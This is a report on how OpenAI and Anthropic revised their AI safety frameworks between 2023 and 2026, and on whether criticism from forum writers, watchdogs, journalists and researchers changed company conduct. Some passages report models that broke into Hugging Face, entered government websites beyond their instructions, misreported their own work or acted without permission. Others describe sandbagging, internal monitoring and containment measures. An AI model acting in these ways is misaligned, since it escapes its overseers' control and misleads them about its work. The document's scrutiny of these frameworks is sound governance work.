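# Public and research-community responses to revised AI safety frameworks, and when criticism changes what companies do

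## What safety frameworks promise, who responds when they change, and how to tell whether criticism worked

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company names the abilities that would make one of its models severely dangerous and commits to safeguards for any model that has them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind issued its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. By early 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI.

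AI safety frameworks deal with catastrophes and leave everyday harms to other policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Companies write these frameworks themselves and revise them often. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by December 2026. Some revisions passed almost unnoticed, while others drew accusations of bad faith. Judging whether such criticism ever changes what a company does requires knowing what the company had promised.

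### An example commitment

Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments, under which a company will have safeguards Y in place if a model can do X. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), a primer on the idea, gives the example of a future model that could coach an amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The "if" part is the capability threshold, or "tripwire" in the primer, which is the level of ability that triggers the commitment. Here the threshold might be a model whose advice gives a malicious person a better than 10 percent chance of success, assuming the person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise in the field.

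Under the "then" part, the company may offer the model to the public only in a form that reliably prevents even determined users from getting such advice. It must also store the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. Both requirements are necessary because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

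Companies cannot easily tell when a model has crossed the threshold, because a direct test would mean building weapons. They instead use easier substitutes, such as questions about laboratory biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be close, so the company has to use its judgment. A cautious company leaves a buffer and acts when test results suggest that the threshold is near.

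If the safeguards are not ready in time, the company in the example does not release or even store the model, and it probably has to stop further development once the warning signs appear. This kind of promise is a pause commitment, and companies' versions vary widely in strength. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the whole policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but the company dropped that language in its 2026 rewrite. Google DeepMind's 2024 text, which Carnegie Endowment quotes, gave the company more room, saying it would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols".

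OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. The 2025 version required the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards strong enough for that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had paused work on Astra in August, when it first suspected the model met that threshold, and had begun rewriting the framework at the same time.

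### Escape clauses and marginal risk

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Many frameworks therefore contain an escape clause that lets the company lower its requirements if a competitor goes ahead without similar safeguards. Carnegie Endowment recommended such clauses for early voluntary commitments. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic's 2023 clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic widened the clause in the second version, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pause commitment was firmer than it was.

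Escape clauses usually rest on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Suppose, hypothetically, that the models already on the market create a 5 percent chance of some catastrophe, and that one more model would raise it to 5.1 percent. The total risk would then be 5.1 percent, and the new model's marginal risk would be 0.1 percentage points. A company may well hold the model back if it judges by total risk, but may release it if it judges by marginal risk. Each of its rivals may do the same, adding another 0.1 points to the total.

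OpenAI put conditions on this reasoning. After a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if it finds that this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are weak because OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Williams and Freund see the same problem with Anthropic's old clause, which gave the company a reason to argue that the marginal increase in risk was small even when it was not.

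### How a company changes its framework

OpenAI's framework documents its procedure more fully. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can do so without the group's participation. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision, but nobody outside OpenAI has a vote at any stage. The company reviews the framework at least once a year.

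A safety framework is voluntary in the sense that the company making the promise also writes, interprets and amends it, without needing a second party's consent as it would with a contract. Anthropic (2026) calls its own policy voluntary at the top of the page where it publishes it. Companies are restrained mostly by reputation, and in some places by law. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that voluntary promises would not hold companies back for long when a lot of money was at stake, and that regulation would eventually have to take over.

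Readers can learn about a revision from a changelog or a redline. A changelog is the company's own summary. OpenAI's for 2025 lists twelve "key changes", which the company selected and described itself. A redline marks every deletion and insertion between the old and new texts, including those a summary leaves out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a changelog at the back, and the company also posts redlines. But the list that Anthropic (2026) had on its website in May included redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 and none for version 3.0, the comprehensive rewrite. A redline of a full rewrite would be hard to read, but without one, readers had to compare the two texts themselves to find out exactly what had been removed.

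### Who responds

Much of the close reading of revised frameworks happens on public forums such as LessWrong, among people who work on AI safety or follow it. Forum writers have no formal power and usually no inside access, but they can compare versions, notice a missing sentence and question company staff who read the same forum. They can also argue that the standard itself is wrong. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, proposes holding companies to the commitments that people would have written in 2020. Someone writing then might have called for a pause once models showed deceptive or misaligned behavior. The writer argues that models have since done so or come close, and that companies should therefore pause.

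Academic and policy researchers produce longer assessments, and some helped design the frameworks they assess. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on the original idea of responsible scaling policies and suggested wording for escape clauses. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure site on its premises. The few researchers with this kind of access can check claims that outsiders have to take on trust, but they work under protocols agreed with the company, including rules on when they may publish.

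Watchdogs compare a company's conduct with its published commitments and complain when the two differ, so their work depends on how specific the commitments are. If a company says "We will publish test results when we release a model," watchdogs can check for the results on the release date. They can check almost nothing if it says "we will strive for appropriate safeguards."

Journalists bring complaints to a wider public and sometimes uncover facts that are awkward for the company. In 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring had not been running on that model because OpenAI had underestimated the model's capabilities.

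Employees see more than any of these groups. At OpenAI, they can ask for a summary of test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations through an internal channel. Anthropic expanded its own reporting channels in early 2026 and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might breach the policy. Former employees can publicly describe how a company understood its promises when it made them, which matters a great deal in disputes over what a promise meant.

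Staff can also influence a company by choosing where to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. "Almost without fail", Amodei writes, those companies then took more interest in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's good influence, and he gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible.

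Investors are newer to safety frameworks. Anthropic's share prospectus discusses a threshold in its safety policy, the point at which AI assistance doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how the wording changed. In an early amendment, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment of 10 November 2026, it said that it had determined the threshold was met, based on expected future models. In the system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, the company gave its view that this particular model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible. But once a safety threshold appears in a securities filing, its wording matters to investors who may never have read the framework.

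Lawmakers can question companies in hearings and letters, and they can use voluntary frameworks as models for binding rules. Frameworks served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Under SB 53, state officials can penalize a company that does not follow its own published framework, a power that other critics do not have.

### Objections of principle and arguments about feasibility

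Critics and defenders of a revision are often answering different questions. An objection of principle holds that the revision is wrong whatever its effects. Some people lost trust in Anthropic after the 2026 rewrite, for instance, because the company had let its pause commitment appear binding and then removed it. A feasibility argument is about whether a company can carry out a commitment and whether doing so would reduce risk. Williams and Freund make one when they conclude that it is better for a company to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow in practice.

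A company can accept the criticism that it broke a promise while rejecting the argument that the promise was unworkable, or the reverse. It might concede that the promise was unworkable and still owe an apology for having made it. The distinction also affects what counts as a successful complaint, because someone who objects to a broken promise wants it restored, while someone who doubts that it was workable may be content with a better substitute.

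### How to tell whether criticism had an effect

The same questions apply to every case:

- Did the text of the framework change, or the company's conduct, or both?
- Was the change one of wording, of procedure or of an actual requirement, or did the company fully reverse its decision?
- Did the company itself attribute the change to criticism?
- What else could explain it, such as a new law, a rival's move, commercial interest or a plan already made?

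A company can rewrite a paragraph of its framework and carry on as before, or halt a training run without changing the document. Changes also differ in size. A clearer definition changes the wording, giving an oversight body the right to call in outside reviewers changes procedure, and raising or lowering the safeguards that a model must have changes a requirement. A full reversal, in which the company restores what it removed or withdraws what it announced, is the clearest sign that it gave way to pressure, although that pressure may not have come from its critics.

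When a company credits criticism for a change, that is useful evidence that the criticism worked. In April 2026 Anthropic amended two passages of its policy and explained that "readers noted two areas" where the language could be clearer. There is little reason to doubt that explanation, but the amendments changed the wording and, by Anthropic's own account, did not significantly alter the substance. Companies have an incentive to credit readers generously for clarifications, since doing so does them no harm. Admitting that outsiders forced a change of policy is more embarrassing, so the lack of an acknowledgment is weaker evidence that criticism failed than an acknowledgment is that it worked.

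Most claims that criticism influenced a company fail to address how to tell whether it did. Critics of the large AI companies publish something nearly every week, so almost any revision comes after some criticism, and the timing alone doesn't show that the criticism caused the change.

OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework in August 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether criticism worked. The company had faced complaints about its safety practices for years, but in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* it attributed its new safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI had also written in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Some revision was therefore due as soon as a model came near that level, with or without complaints, though critics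 may still have influenced its content.

It is harder to tell why OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the company. Researchers had wanted better access, but Amodei had also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators that autumn, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Any of these could have been enough. It is also unclear whether criticism influenced Anthropic, which paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026, after an autumn of public criticism. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company said it wanted to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. That reason may be sincere and complete, or the criticism may have made it more pressing, and the order of events is not enough to tell which.

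A change that matches one specific objection, and that no law or rival had called for, is more likely to be a response to criticism than a general tightening is. A reversal is also more likely to be a response to criticism if the company was defending its old position a few days earlier. Influence is hardest to see when a company drops a planned weakening because it expects an outcry. Comparing published versions of the framework won't reveal the dropped plan, and outsiders may learn of it only if an employee tells them.

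## OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, sixteen months after the first, which OpenAI (2023) had called a "living document". OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, rewrote the conditions for releasing dangerous models, and allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival did without them. By the next day, critics had objected to several of these changes, including one missing from OpenAI's own list of changes.

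### What OpenAI changed

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Risk no higher than Medium after safeguards | For High models, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
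| Condition for further development | Risk no higher than High after safeguards | For Critical models, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Tests of fine-tuned versions | Required | Depends on users' access, for example if OpenAI will release the weights |

OpenAI measures certain abilities, called tracked categories, before each major release. Under the 2025 version of the framework, it tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The ability must have a plausible path to severe harm, it must be measurable, and the harm must be on the scale the framework covers. The risk must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools available in 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

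OpenAI put several risks that did not meet all five criteria into a new group of research categories and promised to develop better tests for them. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI said it could not fully study outside a classified setting, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI also split up the old model autonomy category and kept only self-improvement on the tracked list.

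A model reaches the High level when it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical level when it opens a route with no precedent. In biology, a High model can meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. A Critical model can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human intervention. In self-improvement, a High model has an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, while a Critical model can fully automate AI research. One sign of the Critical level would be several months of sustained progress at a rate that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

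The change to the release rule was smaller than it looks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above Medium risk and would now consider releasing High-risk ones. But the 2023 rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards lowered its risk score enough. OpenAI measured the remaining risk by rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model, a method it called "flawed" in 2025. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons will score low on such a test, even if a user who gets around the refusals can still get the information.

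The new version assesses each safeguard directly, which makes more sense. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because the standard, "sufficiently minimize," has no numerical threshold, and OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards meet it.

### Persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI set the Critical level for persuasion at content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion. Medium was the highest level at which the old rule allowed a release, so the rule could have blocked a more persuasive successor. Dropping the category removed that possible obstacle, though this doesn't show that OpenAI dropped it for commercial reasons.

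OpenAI's stated reasons in the framework were that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address them through its rules on political campaigning, investigations of misuse, and support for state laws on labeling the origin of AI content.

Most of the critics Goldman and Kahn quoted on 16 April made feasibility arguments in the broad sense, since they thought that tracking persuasion would reduce harm. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, wrote that the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue.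 Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral and described a shift toward treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI also defended the change on feasibility grounds, saying that persuasion was hard to test before release and was a vaguer danger than help with a chemical attack. Goldman and Kahn add that persuasive ability is not harmful in itself, citing research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

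In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with OpenAI that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but he did not think this excused the company from tracking the risk. He quoted the old Critical threshold to show how serious it might become. He also had o3, one of OpenAI's own models, evaluate the company's argument, and the output recommended bringing persuasion back as at least a research category. I think Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, because difficulty of measurement is a good reason to move a risk to the research list, as OpenAI did with nuclear weapons, but not to drop it from the framework.

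A risk category close to persuasion returned a year later in another document. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation alongside those for cyber offense, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI attributed the document to the law and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The most direct explanation for the category's return is that regulators asked for it. Critics may also have had some indirect influence, since some members of the European Parliament had complained in 2025 that a draft of the European code made testing for disinformation voluntary.

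### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on narrower material. Testers can use it to estimate how much help a determined attacker could get, because a model with extra training in a field such as virology may do better on a weapons test than the public version.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company had dropped its requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models for safety. In a post on X that Goldman and Kahn quoted, he accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". But he also said that he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated and that updating it wasn't strictly required.

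The framework's text largely supports Adler. OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that almost never refuse, using the best available supporting software, and to match the testing to the access users would have. Its example was "doing finetuning if the weights will be released", which does not apply to most of OpenAI's models because they run only on its own servers. Allowing customers to fine-tune an existing model could still count as a change that required a new assessment. But if OpenAI itself fine-tuned a model below the High level, the resulting model would ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

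None of the twelve entries in OpenAI's changelog mentions the narrower requirement. The entry on testing describes the new approach as providing "more detail". Adler's complaint is therefore a strong objection of principle, since readers who relied on the summary would have missed that OpenAI had reduced what it promised.

OpenAI could have defended the reduction itself by pointing out that attackers cannot use this method unless they have the weights or OpenAI lets them fine-tune the model. But someone who stole the weights could use it, and the framework elsewhere treats theft as a serious threat.

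### The clause on rivals

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the revision, OpenAI said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

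The full framework differs slightly from the announcement. It lets OpenAI make the adjustment when a rival merely develops a dangerous system, which would be hard to confirm from outside. But it limits the adjustment to the relevant area of capability and requires OpenAI to share information showing that its own safeguards are still stronger.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signaling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Both objected on principle, Marcus to eroded promises and Tegmark to companies racing to build systems whose dangers they admitted. In the remarks Fortune published, neither discussed the four conditions.

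OpenAI's best answer to its critics is the requirement to stay more protective than the rival. If every company followed it, two rivals could not keep undercutting each other's safeguards, because each would have to be more protective than the other. But it requires little of OpenAI when the rival has hardly any safeguards.

OpenAI can also take rivals' behavior into account in its ordinary safeguard reviews. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, among other factors. The four conditions do not apply to this review, so OpenAI could give some weight to a careless competitor without invoking the clause or announcing that it had done so.

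OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause as of early December 2026. The rules would have required OpenAI to announce its use publicly, so a use that followed them would be hard to miss. It is much harder to know whether rivals' models have influenced individual release decisions through the baseline review.

### Does the framework require anything?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also posted on LessWrong. He found the new version "clearly better", with a more sensible account of how tests and safeguards fit together. The new version also dealt prominently with the danger of misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) inside the company, while the old one had only one sentence on alignment.

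He mainly criticized OpenAI for listing possible safeguards without saying how much assurance they had to provide. He concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment and called it "totally inadequate", especially for misalignment. This is mostly a feasibility argument, because he was concerned with whether carrying out the framework would make anyone safer. He was also judging it against what the risks required, so he could consistently call it both an improvement and inadequate.

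Coggins and colleagues went further in September 2025, arguing that the framework did not guarantee any risk mitigation. They used affordance theory, which studies what objects make possible for their users. Applying it to a policy means determining whether the text demands an action, so that nobody can work around it, or requests, encourages or merely allows it.

They first compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk drawn from the academic literature. They found that OpenAI gave low priority to 21 of them and, for the other three, requested some evaluations but demanded none. They then looked at who makes the decisions. The chief executive can act without the Safety Advisory Group and controls the resources for risk evaluations. They classed the board committee's ability to hold the chief executive to account also as a request, not a demand.

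They also concluded that OpenAI encouraged the release of models with Medium capabilities for severe harm, because it had removed the Medium label and required no additional safeguards below High. That is a fair description of the 2025 text, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI weakened the framework, since the 2023 version also allowed the release of Medium models.

The paper's main finding partly follows from its method. A company that writes and enforces its own rules can always work around them, so no voluntary framework could contain a demand as the authors define the term. They come close to acknowledging this when they describe the framework as materially nothing more than a PDF file. Their argument is about whether self-regulation can work, and they conclude that AI risks need more robust governance than the industry provides for itself, so a better-worded third version of the framework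 would not satisfy them.

Goldman and Kahn's article contains no reply from OpenAI to its critics. OpenAI gave its reasons for the changes in the framework and the announcement, which it wrote before the criticism appeared.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that usually accompanies a new model. OpenAI had promised in its announcement of the revised framework to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", but it said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

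OpenAI wrote that the framework covers every frontier model it plans to release and gave o1 and o3 as examples, but the framework does not define "frontier". It covers incremental updates only if their capabilities have increased unexpectedly and significantly, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Under this wording, OpenAI could leave out the system card without breaking its promise.

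Outsiders had reason to expect one, though. The announcement listed earlier releases for which OpenAI had published results, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and even o3-mini, a smaller model. Readers could not easily have predicted from that list that OpenAI would treat GPT-4.1 differently.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of recent, powerful models. She thought it useful that OpenAI shared its thinking, but worried that companies were giving risks lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing them. Both complaints are objections of principle, because they concern a company changing its own standards, while her conclusion that voluntary commitments "only go so far" is about feasibility.

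Feasibility is also a point in OpenAI's favor. The company had explained that it was releasing improved models more often and needed automated tests to keep up. A full report on every small update would take time from deeper studies of more dangerous models. These constraints are a reason for a short report or a clear definition, but OpenAI provided neither in the revised framework.

### The first Critical model and the unfinished rewrite

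On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the 2025 framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

The April 2025 rules still applied when OpenAI designated Astra a Critical model, because the update it had planned to make beforehand was not ready. The framework called for a halt to development, but OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new, stricter security controls. It is difficult to judge whether this satisfied the framework, because the 2025 version described safeguards in detail only for the High level.

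When OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, which suggests that the 2025 revision was less thorough than the reaction to it implied. OpenAI also announced new measures that day. Constantin reported that the company had paused about two weeks of training on models intended for release, and that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered. The monitoring was meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

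The new measures for containing and monitoring models inside OpenAI did not restore what critics had asked for in April 2025, when they complained about the framework's treatment of persuasion, fine-tuning and rivals. Stein-Perlman's criticism of the misalignment provisions comes closest to what OpenAI later strengthened, but the company attributed the changes to the Hugging Face breach and to Astra. In the meantime, OpenAI faced an allegation that it had breached the 2025 framework with GPT-5.3-Codex.

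On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

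On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the company's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

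Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Zeff reported that OpenAI was abandoning this release and would work on the safety of future models instead. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

Because of what its own staff had found, OpenAI gave up launching a more capable model that was almost ready to sell. This is good evidence that internal standards can stop a release, but weaker evidence that the Preparedness Framework can. The standard Jain described concerned honesty and staying within instructions, and the published explanations did not mention a capability threshold. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI could answer the danger of a misaligned model with "one or more" of several kinds of assurance,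 so it might have argued that close monitoring made up for the model's dishonesty. Whatever standard stopped the release seems to have been stricter than the published one, which is reassuring about this decision but gives outsiders little to hold the company to next time.

Outside pressure may have contributed. Beaumont reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was expected to attend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. The company also had a commercial reason, since customers do not want an agent that misreports its own work. The evidence is strongest that the employees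 who tested the model changed the company's mind, because OpenAI itself cited their findings.

On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a fuller account of its current practice that sets out safeguards for three stages: research, internal use, and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), summarized the most concrete measures. OpenAI trains its models in an environment without internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

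These are specific enough for an embedded assessor to test, unlike most of the safeguards in the 2025 framework. But they are descriptions of current practice, which are easier to change than commitments, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised new version by early December 2026.

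## Anthropic's smaller revisions of 2024 and 2025 and the forum writers who found them

Anthropic revised its framework more often than OpenAI did, and usually in smaller steps. It published version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, version 2.1 in March 2025 and version 2.2 in May 2025. Forum writers compared the old and new wording and found changes that Anthropic had left out of its summaries or described there as minor. The writers also made mistakes, some of which an Anthropic employee corrected on the same forums.

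The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse of a model and theft of its weights, and Anthropic intended ASL-4 for even more dangerous models.

### The October 2024 rewrite

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | After a fourfold increase, or after six months of other improvements |
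| Safety margin | Tests should give warning well before the danger point, with a sixfold buffer | Informal forecasts of how much models will improve |
| Autonomy | A model that passes half of a set of autonomy tasks needs ASL-3 | A similar ability leads to more tests and faster preparation |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Many specific measures, such as dozens of hours of expert attacks per topic | General standards that Anthropic must show it has met |
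| ASL-4 | Define the capabilities and warning-sign tests before training an ASL-3 model | Add thresholds to the policy and test against them before deploying an ASL-3 model |

Effective compute counts both the computing power used to train a model and improvements in training methods.

Zach Stein-Perlman picked out several of these changes in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). He accepted the six-month interval for the time being but objected to the word "routinely". Anthropic had promised to check routinely whether full tests were due, without saying how often. If it checked after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, a model could go more than six months without full tests. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the rewrite replied that the policy already contained the six-month limit. Stein-Perlman answered that he was less worried about late tests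 than about wording that made it unclear what Anthropic had promised.

Stein-Perlman also thought the policy failed the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, a prominent skeptic of AI catastrophe. A policy passes if it would be sufficient even at a company that did not take the risks seriously. Version 2.0 relied heavily on Anthropic's judgment, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether safeguards were good enough. He wanted strong outside auditing instead.

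SaferAI, which rates companies' frameworks, called the new version weaker and vaguer. Stein-Perlman agreed that it was vaguer and that Anthropic had set a much higher threshold for automated AI research, but he did not think the security standard was weaker. He had first criticized that standard as too vague, but changed his mind when another commenter pointed out that it was more precise about which attackers Anthropic had to stop. He concluded that nobody knew yet which defenses would work best, so promising particular ones could waste resources.

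Along with the rewrite, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0:

- It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step.
- It had not designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold buffer.

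Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than minimal risk. It dealt with the first and last by relaxing the rules, doubling the time allowed between tests and dropping the buffer. Both decisions may have been sensible, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could measure the buffer reliably. But they also meant that the new policy allowed two things that had counted as failures under the old one.

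Stein-Perlman said he had already raised the problem with the autonomy tasks, so he may have prompted that disclosure, although Anthropic did not credit him. He had also accused the company of misrepresenting one of its thresholds as a mere early warning. The Anthropic employee disputed this, and another commenter checked the documents and found that the employee was basically right, though the early-warning test looked badly chosen. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation, apologized, and kept the mistaken text in a footnote.

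### The footnote on insiders

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed a footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which sets out how well Anthropic must protect model weights from theft by criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and others. In the old footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

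Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Under version 2.2, ASL-3 security no longer has to be able to stop an engineer whose job allows such a request from copying the weights, even if that engineer has no skill at stealing data.

The larger change concerned employees who might steal the weights for themselves, for a criminal group or for a rival company. Excluding state-compromised insiders mattered less, because version 2.0 had already excluded governments that specifically targeted Anthropic, including through its staff.

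Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers that called for ASL-3 security. The first danger was a model that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger depended on many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. The second was a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company worried mainly that such a model would sabotage its work from inside, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

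Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disputed both reasons in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025). He argued that a stolen model could spread widely, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model that can do AI research to speed up its own work. He also pointed out that outside criminals often get into a company by hacking an employee and using that person's access, so if Anthropic could not stop its own engineers, it might not be able to stop the cybercrime groups that the standard still covered.

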